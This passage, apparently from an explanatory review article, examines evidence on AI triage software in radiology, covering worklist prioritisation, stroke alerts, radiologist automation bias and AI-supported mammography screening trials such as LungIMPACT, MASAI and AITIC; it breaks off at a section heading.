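The researchers also excluded 5,327 of the original 16,579 scans, almost a third, because the records showed the report finished before the scan. Staff entered the scan's completion time by hand, sometimes late, while the software logged the report time automatically. A late entry is more likely to produce an impossible time when the report was quick, so the exclusions probably removed many of the fastest reports. Thompson and colleagues argue that the exclusions should barely change the difference between the two periods because they treated both the same way. That is reasonable if staff entered times late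 equally often in both periods, but the paper does not establish this.

The study did not measure the wait for patients without an embolism, but a rough estimate suggests it grew very little. Most of the exams these radiologists read were not CT for embolism, and at the accuracy in the FDA record, the tool would have flagged only about 0.5% of the exams in their queue. If each flagged patient's scan was read half an hour sooner, the other patients would each have waited about ten seconds longer on average.

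This may also explain why the slowest embolism reports did not get noticeably slower. In working hours, radiologists reported 97.5% of embolisms within 199 minutes, down from 425. Off-hours, that time rose only from 175 minutes to 186. If the tool missed about one embolism in ten, as its FDA record implies, some of those missed patients should be among the slowest cases.

### Why the field results disagree

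Earlier studies of the same kind of tool seem to contradict each other. Thompson and colleagues cite three on suspected embolism. Schmuelling and colleagues (2021) found that reports came 7 minutes sooner after a hospital introduced AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rothenberg and colleagues (2023) saw the mean time fall from 52.1 to 44.0 minutes, which was also not statistically significant. Batra and colleagues (2023) reported a significant reduction of 12 minutes.

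The results conflict mostly on statistical significance. All three studies and the Chicago one found shorter turnaround times, by between 7 and 22 minutes in the busier case. These times vary so much from scan to scan that a reduction of this size is hard to distinguish from chance, even with hundreds of patients.

Results differ more for incidental embolism, a clot found on a scan ordered for another reason. Topff and colleagues (2023) reported that the median turnaround fell from 7,772 minutes, more than five days, to 148 minutes. Savage and colleagues (2024) found no significant change. A flag can save far more time on a scan that would otherwise sit in a routine queue for days than on one that a radiologist would have opened within the hour. A hospital considering such a tool should find out how long its scans wait now, since that limits how much time the tool can save.

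Published results may also not represent smaller hospitals, because large academic centres run most of these studies. Thompson and colleagues point out that such centres often have more radiologists or a non-AI system for picking out urgent scans. Either one leaves less for the AI to improve.

Some studies report far larger time savings because they changed more than the order of the list. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists in Singapore read 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival. After a four-week break, the radiologists read the same X-rays again with an AI-sorted list and software that drafted the reports. Mean turnaround fell from 876 minutes to 82.

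Reordering cannot explain that result, because times for normal X-rays, which the AI sent to the back of the queue, also fell, from 826 minutes to 88. The drafting software had cut the median time to produce a report from 2 minutes to about half a minute, and faster reading shortens the wait for everyone. In the queue example, reducing the mean reading time from 10 minutes to 8 cuts the average wait from 40 minutes to 14 without any reordering.

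The Singapore study also started timing when the radiologist began a session, so its figures do not measure how long any patient waited. A mean of 876 minutes (nearly 15 hours) is longer than a normal shift and probably includes time when no one was reading. Sridharan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the sorted list from that of the drafting software.

### Emergencies that the tools do not look for

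Most triage tools look for a single condition, and a department may run several of them on one worklist. Patients with an urgent condition that none of the tools targets can wait longer, because every flagged scan can go ahead of theirs.

Mastrianni and colleagues built multi-QuCAD, an extension of QuCAD, to estimate the effect. Their main example is a queue of brain CT scans that includes three kinds of emergency: large vessel occlusion (a blockage in a major artery that supplies the brain), subdural haemorrhage (bleeding between the membranes that cover the brain) and subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding in the fluid-filled space around the brain). The simulated department has one AI tool for occlusions and another for subdural haemorrhage, but none for subarachnoid haemorrhage.

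The tools save more time for both targeted groups as the department gets busier, but patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage are, in the paper's words, "significantly delayed". A rough calculation from the paper's inputs and the formulas above shows that if one radiologist takes 30 minutes per scan at a load of 80%, the average wait without AI is 120 minutes for every group. With the two tools, it is about 38 minutes for an occlusion, 37 for a subdural haemorrhage and 139 for a subarachnoid haemorrhage.

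The delay is much larger than the ten seconds in Chicago, partly because these two tools together flag about 23% of the queue. It also affects patients for whom time matters. In the simulation, Mastrianni and colleagues ranked subarachnoid haemorrhage as more urgent than subdural haemorrhage, but the subdural patients went first because a vendor had made a tool for their condition.

The department could rank the flags by urgency, so that a possible occlusion goes ahead of a possible subdural haemorrhage. In the simulation, this saved more time for occlusions and slightly less for subdural haemorrhages. The subarachnoid patients waited about as long as before because they had no flags to rank.

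A less specific subdural tool would help patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage. The tool reads all plain head CTs, including theirs, and moves some of these patients' scans forward by mistake. When the researchers raised its false-positive rate far enough, subarachnoid patients began to save time, but subdural patients waited longer than they had with the more specific tool.

The example probably overstates this risk. The researchers could not find accuracy figures for subdural haemorrhage alone, so they used the average for 12 FDA-cleared tools that detect bleeding inside the skull. A real tool of that kind would probably flag many subarachnoid haemorrhages as well. The same argument applies to any other emergency without a tool, and a department can identify those from its own list of critical findings.

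These predictions about brain scans have not yet been tested against field data. Mastrianni and colleagues explain that a test would need the diagnosis and timestamps for every patient on a mixed worklist, which are hard to obtain. They know of no earlier work that measured the delay to patients whom AI moves down the list, although the FDA has cleared more than 87 triage devices over the past decade. Studies of turnaround time have almost always tracked the patients who were supposed to benefit.

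### The longest waits

AI triage can shorten the average wait while a few patients wait dangerously long. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) examined this in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*. They simulated about a million chest X-rays, using arrival and reporting times from a university hospital in Hamburg. Their AI checked for eight findings and sorted the list by urgency, with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) at the top.

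The researchers tested the AI at two thresholds, one with few false alarms and the other with few missed findings. The table shows the time from X-ray to report for patients with pneumothorax.

| Simulated worklist | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80.1 min | 890 min |
| AI with few false alarms | 35.6 min | 1,178 min |
| AI with few misses | 36.7 min | 1,293 min |
| AI with few false alarms, plus a waiting-time cap | 38.5 min | 979 min |
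| Perfect AI | 30.3 min | 320 min |

When its threshold was set to give few false alarms, the AI missed 18% of pneumothoraces and sent them towards the back of the list. The average wait fell by more than half, but the longest wait grew by almost five hours. Lowering the threshold until the AI missed only 5% did not shorten the longest wait. The AI missed fewer patients, but each one it missed probably had more falsely flagged scans ahead of theirs.

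The remedy was a *waiting-time cap*, under which the software gives a scan the highest priority once it has waited for a set time, whatever its AI score. The cap cut the longest pneumothorax wait by 199 minutes and added only 2.9 minutes to the average.

In Baltruschat and colleagues' figures, the longest waits for pneumothorax and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) were longer with AI prioritisation than without it, even with a cap. For pneumothorax, the difference with the cap was 89 minutes. For pleural effusion, the longest wait was 932 minutes with reading in order of arrival, 2,144 with AI and 1,357 with AI and a cap. The researchers nevertheless conclude that prioritisation with a cap keeps the longest waits as short as reading in order of arrival does.

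The single longest wait is also a poor measure, because it describes only one of tens of thousands of simulated pneumothoraces. The time within which radiologists report 99% of pneumothoraces would be more informative, and a real department could monitor it.

A cap that is too long takes effect only after the patient has come to harm. If it is too short for a department with a large backlog, most scans will reach it and the list will return to roughly the order of arrival. The Hamburg model also ranked findings only by whether they were present, so a small pneumothorax that the ward already knew about went ahead of a large new effusion.

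### Stroke trials

An earlier report is useful only if someone acts on it sooner. Stroke is a promising case for AI because doctors can treat a large vessel occlusion by pulling the clot out through a catheter (thrombectomy), which works better the sooner it starts.

*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised stepped-wedge trial of 243 thrombectomy patients in four Houston-area hospitals. All the hospitals began without the software's alerts and switched them on one after another, in random order except that the main academic hospital went last. This design separates the effect of the alerts from general improvement over time better than a simple before-and-after comparison does.

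After adjustment for age, sex and stroke severity, thrombectomy began 11.2 minutes sooner with the software. The proportion of patients who regained functional independence did not differ. Mortality fell from 31% to 13%, but the researchers did not adjust these figures for differences between the groups, and patients in the AI period had slightly less brain damage on their first CT. An 11-minute gain seems too small to explain such a large drop in deaths.

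The trial tested software that sent an alert to the phones of the whole stroke team, not a reordered worklist. The team could view the images and message each other in the same app. This probably saves time by bringing the team together sooner, whether or not a radiologist has opened the scan. A hospital that buys only a sorted list therefore has little reason to expect the same 11-minute saving.

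Before-and-after studies in stroke are mixed, perhaps for the same reason. In *Impact of an automated large vessel occlusion detection tool on clinical workflow*, radiology reports took 22 minutes on average, down from 31, but the time from arrival to treatment did not change. In *Non-Contrast Computed Tomography-Based Triage and Notification for Large Vessel Occlusion Stroke*, the time from arrival to thrombectomy fell by 30 minutes (confidence interval 4 to 56). Neurologists in that hospital also examined patients 16 minutes sooner after the CT, which suggests that the alert reached the people who had to act. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also reported faster treatment. That study included 222 patients and had an author from the software's vendor.

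### The LungIMPACT trial

The largest randomised test of prioritisation itself is LungIMPACT, which Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. It covered 93,326 chest X-rays at five National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England, all requested by general practitioners. On randomly selected days, the software flagged abnormal X-rays in the worklist so that staff could report them at once. Radiologists could see the AI's marks on the image in both groups, so the trial isolates the effect of prioritisation.

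| Median time from X-ray | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| To report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| To any later CT | 53 days | 53 days |
| To CT, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| To lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| To start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. Stage at diagnosis did not differ. Woznitza and colleagues conclude that NHS services should leave out worklist prioritisation when they install chest X-ray AI for these patients.

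The result is unsurprising, because prioritisation saved 13 hours in a process that takes more than six weeks. The researchers designed the trial to detect a ten-day improvement in time to diagnosis, and with 558 cancers it was too small to detect a half-day improvement. But the CT results are precise enough to show that patients did not move through the next step noticeably faster. English hospitals are short of CT scanners and staff, so a patient whose report arrives on Tuesday instead of Wednesday may get the same CT appointment.

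Even the 13-hour difference may overstate the software's benefit, because prioritisation could have delayed X-rays in the comparison group. Half of those X-rays waited 47 hours or more, so many were still in the queue the next day. If prioritisation was in use that day, newly flagged X-rays could have gone ahead of them.

An earlier trial, *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of x rays of the chest* (2022), shows that faster reporting can matter when it changes the next step in a patient's care. Radiographers, the staff who take X-rays, reported them immediately, and patients with suspicious results could go straight to CT. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32 without AI, although only 49 patients had cancer. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that AI might achieve something similar if a person immediately reviewed every X-ray it flagged and, when the reviewer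 agreed, the patient promptly had further tests, but their trial did not test this.

Missed cancers caused far longer delays than the reading queue did, and reordering the list does not help patients whose cancers are missed. When both the AI and the radiologist called the X-ray normal, the 33 patients who turned out to have lung cancer waited a median of 177 days for the diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both called it abnormal.

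AuntMinnie's trade news report *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing* covered interim LungIMPACT results from 2024 that seemed to show an effect on CT. The final analysis did not find that effect.

The UK government is paying to put chest X-ray AI in every NHS trust in England by 2029. Its *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (June 2026) cites "early data" that radiologists now analyse scans in an average of 4 days, compared with 8 days previously for the most complex cases. It gives no comparison group and describes the software as a second pair of eyes, which is a different role from sorting the reading list. LungIMPACT cannot show whether AI second reading is worth paying for, because both of its groups had the AI's marks on the screen.

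## Does the AI's sorting change how the radiologist reads?

The waiting times in the queue example hold only if the radiologist reads flagged and unflagged scans the same way. The safety case for prioritisation depends on the same assumption, because an ordinary read is supposed to catch whatever the AI misses. But the radiologist usually knows which scans the AI flagged, and other doctors may act on a flag before she has read the scan.

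### The FDA's warning about stroke software

In April 2022, the US regulator wrote to health care providers about CADt software that looks for large vessel occlusions. FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022) cites "information from real-world use" suggesting that providers might not know what this software is for. The letter includes no count of errors or injured patients, but FDA warned that misuse could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death. It made five recommendations:

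- Never use the software in place of an imaging physician's interpretation.
- Remember that it cannot rule out an occlusion, so an unflagged scan may still show one.
- Recognise that it can improve workflow when staff use it to prioritise scans and not to diagnose.
- Recognise that every scan stays in the queue, and that a physician still interprets the unflagged ones to the usual standard.
- Find out which arteries the manufacturer designed and tested the software to check.

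The software may leave a scan unflagged because it missed a clot in an artery it checked, because the clot is in an artery it does not cover, or because it could not process the images. A doctor who sees no flag may not know which of these happened.

In July 2023, FDA added a study by Kunst and colleagues (2023) to the letter but left the letter's recommendations unchanged. According to a summary by the American College of Radiology (ACR, 2023), whose journal published the study, it tested two widely used products on data from two US medical centres. Both products detected clots in the internal carotid artery and in M1, the first segment of the middle cerebral artery, about as sensitively as their manufacturers had reported. They did worse in M2, the next segment, and in smaller branches, and in "quite a few cases" they could not interpret the images.

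Later work found similar gaps. *Performance of An Automated Algorithm in Large and Medium Vessel Occlusion Detection* (Sriwastwa, Aziz and colleagues, 2024) compared Viz.ai's software with radiologists' reports for 3,576 patients with suspected stroke. Sensitivity was 91% for large occlusions in the arteries that supply the front of the brain, but only 73% for all large vessel occlusions, so more than a quarter of patients with a large occlusion would have had no flag. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* cites a sensitivity of 69.2% for M2 clots in one multicentre evaluation, and notes that patients with these more distant clots may still benefit from thrombectomy.

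In *CATalyze-AI* (2026), a study of a stroke network, doctors did not always treat the AI's result as final when it rated an occlusion unlikely. On plain CT, 69 patients got this low rating, and 20 of them had a thrombectomy. On CT angiography, which uses dye to show the arteries, 54 patients got it, and 14 of them had a thrombectomy. This was a high-risk group, since nearly half of all the patients with an AI rating had a thrombectomy. A low rating would be more reliable among ordinary emergency patients.

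The ACR's larger concern is that the alert may bypass the radiologist. Manufacturers often send the AI result to stroke doctors' phones within minutes, with little or no warning that it is for triage only. A doctor may mistake it for a diagnosis, especially when no radiologist is available to read the scan at once. Thrombectomy began sooner with such phone alerts in the Houston trial, so they probably save time despite this risk. Vivek Bansal, a physician quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, suggested that any over-reliance may come from teams trying to do the right thing under tight time limits.

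The ACR represents radiologists, so it is hardly neutral about software that bypasses them, but the FDA had already raised a similar concern. It is still unknown how often doctors treat an unflagged scan as clear. The review *Automated vessel occlusion software in acute ischemic stroke* (2025) notes a "surprising lack of information" about who uses this software and how well it performs in unbiased real-world settings.

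### How radiologists responded to an embolism tool

There is more evidence on what radiologists do with flags for pulmonary embolism. The working paper *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 CT scans for suspected embolism and the 389 radiologists who signed the reports. The scans came from eight sites in one academic health system, which introduced an AI tool in stages between August 2019 and July 2022.

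When the AI detects an embolism, it moves the scan to the top of the list and shows a bright orange alert. The alert includes a preview of the key image with a heat map over the suspicious region. Otherwise, the scan keeps its place and has a grey indicator. The orange alert therefore shows the radiologist where to look as well as which scan to prioritise.

The tool could rarely change the reading order because, for the median radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after the scan had been opened. The study therefore mostly shows how radiologists respond to a flag on a scan they are already reading, and it cannot isolate the effect of moving that scan up the list.

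The researchers had AI results for 53,880 scans, divided as follows.

| Share of scans | Radiologist diagnosed embolism | Radiologist did not |
|---|---|---|
| Orange alert | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| Grey indicator | 1.6% | 87.8% |

On average, a radiologist agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. The bottom row covers only 1.6% of all scans but about 15% of the embolisms that radiologists diagnosed. If they had treated grey as clear, they would have missed roughly one in seven of those embolisms.

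Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept the AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones, but radiologists who ignored the AI could also agree with its negative results more often. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 patients have an embolism, the AI has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, and the radiologist is always right and never looks at the AI result. The AI flags 900 patients with an embolism and 180 without, so she agrees with 83% of its positive results. She agrees with 99% of its negative results, because most patients have no embolism and the AI rarely flags them.

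### Learning or automation bias?

Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive flags in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They disagreed with only 2–3% of negative results throughout.

Radiologists who begin rejecting fewer of the AI's flags may have learned that it is usually right, by seeing what happened to patients whose flags they had rejected. They may also have stopped checking the flags as carefully, which would be automation bias. The rejection rate alone is not enough to tell which happened. Suppose a radiologist used to reject 30 of every 100 flags and now rejects 12. If 88 of the flags are correct, at least 18 of her earlier rejections were wrong, and she has improved if the 12 she now rejects are the false ones. But if only 70 are correct, her 30 earlier rejections may all have been right, and she now accepts at least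 18 false alarms. Those patients could then receive blood thinners they do not need, which can cause bleeding.

It is also uncertain whether individual radiologists changed much. The yearly figures are simple averages across sites, and only three sites had the tool at the start, so sites that joined later may have lowered the average. The developer also improved the interface during the study. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals may have encouraged radiologists to agree with the AI to limit missed diagnoses and legal liability.

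If radiologists had simply begun to accept more flags, they should have diagnosed more embolisms. The AI flagged about 11% of scans, so a fall in rejections from 30% to 12% would raise the share of all scans with an embolism diagnosis by about two percentage points. The researchers saw no clear change in that share, but it varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, which could hide such a rise. The flags may also have become more accurate.

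Radiologists also used the alerts in different ways. The study recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the preview image. Those who looked at the preview for about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of flags. Agreement was 81% both among those who rarely looked (8% of alerts) and among those who looked most (45%). The researchers suggest that those who rarely looked bypassed the AI, while those who looked most examined its evidence and found reasons to reject it. That is plausible, but many individual rates are based on very few scans. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month while the AI was in use and so saw about seven flags a year.

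### Why agreement is not accuracy

The study takes each diagnosis from the radiologist's report, which she signed with the AI result available, and has no independent record of which patients had an embolism. A scan therefore counts as agreement if she and the AI both miss a clot, or if she accepts a false alarm from the AI.

Follow-up scans may not settle whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. When the radiologist had diagnosed an embolism that the AI did not flag on the first scan, the radiologist and the AI both called the second scan negative in 54% of cases. When the radiologist had rejected an AI flag, both called the second scan negative in 65% of cases and positive in 31%.

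A negative second scan cannot show that the radiologist was wrong to diagnose an embolism on the first. Patients with a diagnosed embolism normally receive blood thinners, which stop the clot from growing while the body breaks it down. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both found an embolism on the first scan, they both found one again in only 36% of repeat scans. A positive second scan is more worrying if the radiologist had rejected the AI's flag on the first, but the clot could have formed between the scans.

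The groups are also very small. The published percentages are consistent with 48 patients whose embolism only the radiologist had found and 26 whose embolism only the AI had found, so the 31% is probably eight people. Doctors usually repeat a scan because something still worries them, so these patients poorly represent the other 96%.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged, but in their data the share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.3% before the AI to 5.1% afterwards, a larger difference than chance would normally produce. One-year mortality barely changed. The later period included the pandemic and a much larger share of emergency patients, so the rise is not good evidence against the AI. But the paper also does not show that the AI had no effect on patient outcomes.

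### When sorting changes how common disease is

Sorting could change how a radiologist reads even without an alert on the screen, because it changes the mix of scans in front of her. In the hypothetical department, where 1% of all scans show disease, she would first read a flagged pile where one scan in 12 shows disease, then an unflagged pile where one in 892 does.

People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. In radiology, this *prevalence effect* means that readers call a scan abnormal less readily when disease is rare among the scans they read. Some adjustment is reasonable, since a faint shadow is more likely to be cancer in a pile where cancer is common. But the diseased scans in the unflagged pile are the ones the AI missed, so those patients depend entirely on the radiologist when she has least reason to expect disease.

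Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested how radiologists read a set of mammograms in which cancer is common. They took past screening mammograms from 758 Swedish women, half of whom were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years. Three breast radiologists shared the double reading and the final discussions about recall, without knowing how many of the women had cancer. They read every mammogram without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with the AI's scores and marks visible. The table compares their decisions with those the original radiologists made about the same mammograms during routine screening.

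| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity | Healthy women recalled, of 379 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% | 6 |
| Study without AI | 81% | 67% | 124 |
| Study with AI | 75% | 86% | 53 |

The study radiologists found 75 more cancers than the original readers but recalled about 20 times as many healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues believe the radiologists gradually noticed how much cancer there was and unconsciously began to recall women more readily.

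Prevalence is probably not the whole explanation. The original readers were different people, and they could see a woman's biopsy history and any symptoms she had reported. The study radiologists had neither, nor did they have earlier mammograms for comparison. Their decisions affected no real patients, so a false alarm had no consequences for them. A fairer test would have the same radiologists read the same mammograms in lists with different proportions of cancer cases.

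With the AI, the study radiologists' recall decisions moved closer to those in ordinary screening. They recalled 71 fewer healthy women but found 23 fewer cancers. The researchers had set the AI's threshold to match the specificity of an average radiologist in a normal screening programme, where cancer is rare. The AI reading always came second, so practice may explain some of the change. Even so, in a department that shows AI output on a sorted list, the high prevalence of cancer among flagged cases may increase recalls while the AI's threshold reduces them.

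The low-prevalence pile matters more for prioritisation, but the study did not include one. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect radiologists reading such a pile to become less sensitive and more specific. They recommend that programmes monitor each radiologist's performance after introducing AI, because the size of these effects may be impossible to predict.

A real sorted list would also contain far less cancer than 50%. In a Spanish study covered in AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, radiologists read only the riskiest third of exams, and both cancer detection and recalls rose by about 15%. Both increases fit the prevalence effect, but the radiologists also had far fewer exams to read, which may have helped them find more cancers.

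### Setting the threshold when disease is rare

The AI's threshold determines how common disease is in each pile. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (2026), Bernstein, Chung and colleagues simulated different thresholds on 114,229 screening mammograms from San Francisco. Of these, 864 (0.76%) were followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year. Bernstein calls this use of AI "triage", but in his interview in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) he makes clear that he means rule-out. The figures are still useful for prioritisation because they show how many cancers fall on each side of the threshold.

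The study used Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer within a year. Bernstein and colleagues compared two thresholds. The higher one, a score of 0.20, maximizes the sum of sensitivity and specificity, a common statistical choice called Youden's J. They chose the lower one, 0.05, so that rule-out would not increase missed cancers overall, under an assumption about how radiologists read the remaining scans.

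| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms below the threshold | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
| Of those, found by radiologists in routine reading | 30 | 141 |
| Cancers above the threshold that radiologists had missed | 129 | 66 |
| Prevalence below the threshold | 0.12% | 0.26% |
| Prevalence above the threshold | 1.1% | 2.2% |

At the higher threshold, rule-out misses the 141 cancers that radiologists had found in the low-scoring group. Bernstein and colleagues assume that radiologists read the remaining mammograms better, because there are fewer of them and a larger share show cancer. If radiologists found 30% of the 66 cancers they had previously missed among these mammograms, they would recover 20, leaving 121 additional misses. Even if they found all 66, there would still be 75 more missed cancers than before. The threshold that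 looks best statistically is a poor choice here because it is chosen by weighting the rates of missed cancers and false alarms equally, although a missed cancer is usually far more harmful.

At the lower threshold, rule-out loses 30 cancers. If radiologists then found 30% of the 129 cancers they had previously missed, they would recover about 39, which is how the researchers estimate that the caseload could shrink by 36% with no additional missed cancers. The researchers make clear that the 30% is hypothetical. Radiologists would have to find at least 23% of the previously missed cancers to offset the 30 lost, and if they found only 10%, the programme would miss 17 more cancers than before.

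The prevalence effect offers little support for such a large improvement at this threshold. The AI's sorting raises prevalence in the remaining pile only from 0.76% to 1.1%, a difference a radiologist would hardly notice. Having about a third fewer scans to read might help her more. If she did call more scans abnormal, she would also raise more false alarms, which the simulation does not include.

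With prioritisation, radiologists would still read the low-scoring mammograms, so they could still find the 141 cancers below the higher threshold. But only about one in 380 of those mammograms shows cancer. If radiologists found 30% of the 66 cancers they had missed in the high-scoring group but began to miss 14% of those 141, the gain and the loss would cancel out. Both percentages are hypothetical. Bernstein and colleagues propose measuring the improvement in the high-scoring group by having radiologists read the same cases without AI and then with AI at several thresholds. To cover prioritisation, the experiment would also have to include the low-scoring group.

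## What happens when AI decides which scans need fewer readers, or none?

Unlike prioritisation, routing removes one of the two readers from low-scoring scans, and rule-out removes both. Deferral also removes readers, but only from scans that the software classifies with high confidence, so it needs a confidence measure as well as a risk score.

### Risk and uncertainty

A risk score estimates how likely a scan is to show disease, while uncertainty describes how far to trust that estimate. Sarah Verboom, a researcher at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, argues in The ASCO Post that AI should give both a probability of cancer and a rating of how certain that estimate is.

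A scan can be low-risk and uncertain at the same time. Suppose a developer trains five versions of one model and averages their scores. On one mammogram, all five give a 2% probability of cancer. On another, which shows a scar from old surgery, four give 0% and one gives 10%. Both averages are 2%, so a rule based on risk alone treats the two women identically. But something in the second mammogram raised one version's score, and a radiologist should probably look at it.

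Developers can put a number on uncertainty in several ways, and some of them would miss this case. The standard deviation of the five scores is 0 for the first mammogram and 4 percentage points for the second, so it separates them. Another common measure, entropy, is calculated from a probability p:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is highest, at 1, when p is 50%, and falls towards 0 as p approaches 0% or 100%. If the developer calculates it from the average score, both mammograms have an entropy of 0.14, because the average is the only input. Such a rule depends only on how far the risk score is from 50%, although it may be labelled a measure of certainty in the product.

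### Routing: the MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported screening, in which only scans with the top risk score of 10 had two readers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The counts in the table come from ecancer, a cancer news site.

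| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

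MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers set in advance. The margin was 20%, so AI-supported screening would pass if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times that of double reading. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening passed narrowly.

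The same interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI lowers the rate (p = 0.41). ecancer reports "a 12% reduction", which is the observed difference but could easily be due to chance. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer of more aggressive subtypes (43 compared with 59). Gommers and colleagues present these differences as descriptive.

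The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant but is easy to misread. Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, which was 338 of 420 in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the other group. Random assignment should give both groups nearly the same number of cancers, yet the AI group had 65 more known cancers. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers.

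Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have appeared as interval cancers during the follow-up. Some would have turned up at the next screening round, so AI brought their diagnosis forward. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm. If double reading had found 11 more cancers and left 11 fewer interval cancers, its sensitivity would have risen to 77%, an increase less than half the size of the observed gain. Results from the next round would help distinguish earlier diagnosis from overdiagnosis, because earlier diagnosis should leave fewer cancers to find in the AI group.

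### What MASAI says about routing itself

In the AI group, the software both routed scans and showed radiologists its marks on high-scoring ones. Radiologists also knew the level of suspicion the AI had assigned. A comment quoted in El País' *El cribado con ayuda de la IA mejora la detección temprana* (2026) suggests that knowing this probably influenced their decisions and helped them miss fewer cancers in high-risk exams.

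Routing alone is unlikely to explain why screening found 29% more cancers, since its direct effect is to remove a reader. Norwegian data allow a rough estimate of how many cancers would be missed without that reader. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* covers 949 cancers found by double reading, which an AI system had scored on the same ten-point scale. Only 69 scored below 10, and for 21 of those, just one of the two radiologists had raised a concern. If one of the two, chosen at random, had read these scans alone, she would have missed about half of the 21, or roughly 10 of the 949 cancers (1%).

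By that estimate, routing slightly reduces the number of cancers found, while the marks and scores increase it by more than the net gain in MASAI. To test this, a trial would need one group with double reading and AI marks and another with routing but no marks. A programme that uses the score only to assign readers has no good reason to expect MASAI's results. In the Australian simulation, that version of routing found fewer cancers than double reading.

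The effect of the routing rule also depends on the software version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7 of the Transpara software, which MASAI used, with version 2.1. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. A programme that updated the software but kept the same rule would therefore send about half as many of these cancers to a single reader. A future update could have the opposite effect.

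### Rule-out: the AITIC trial

AITIC is the Spanish study mentioned earlier, in which radiologists read only the riskiest third of exams. It used the same version of Transpara as MASAI but gave it a larger role. Under the AI strategy, scans that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal on the software's score alone, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports results for 31,301 women who attended screening between March 2022 and January 2024.

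The study used a paired design, in which every scan went through both the AI strategy and standard double reading in parallel, so no woman's scan actually went unread.

| Outcome | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Scans that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The workload fell by 63.6% and the detection rate rose by 15.2%. But recalls rose by 14.8% (confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%), and the AI strategy failed its non-inferiority test for recall. AuntMinnie reported that it passed, which contradicts the trial's abstract.

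The failure means that more women had further tests. The rates imply about 220 extra recalls and 30 extra cancers detected, or one cancer for every seven extra recalls. Ordinary recalls in this programme had nearly the same yield, so the failure doesn't mean that radiologists chose the extra women badly. But about 190 more women without cancer would have been recalled, and a programme has to decide whether detecting 30 more cancers justifies that.

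Nearly all the extra cancers were found with ordinary digital mammography. Some of the women had tomosynthesis instead, which combines X-ray images from several angles into a layered picture of the breast. For them, the AI strategy reduced the reading workload by 65.5%, and neither cancer detection nor recalls changed noticeably.

### What the paired design reveals

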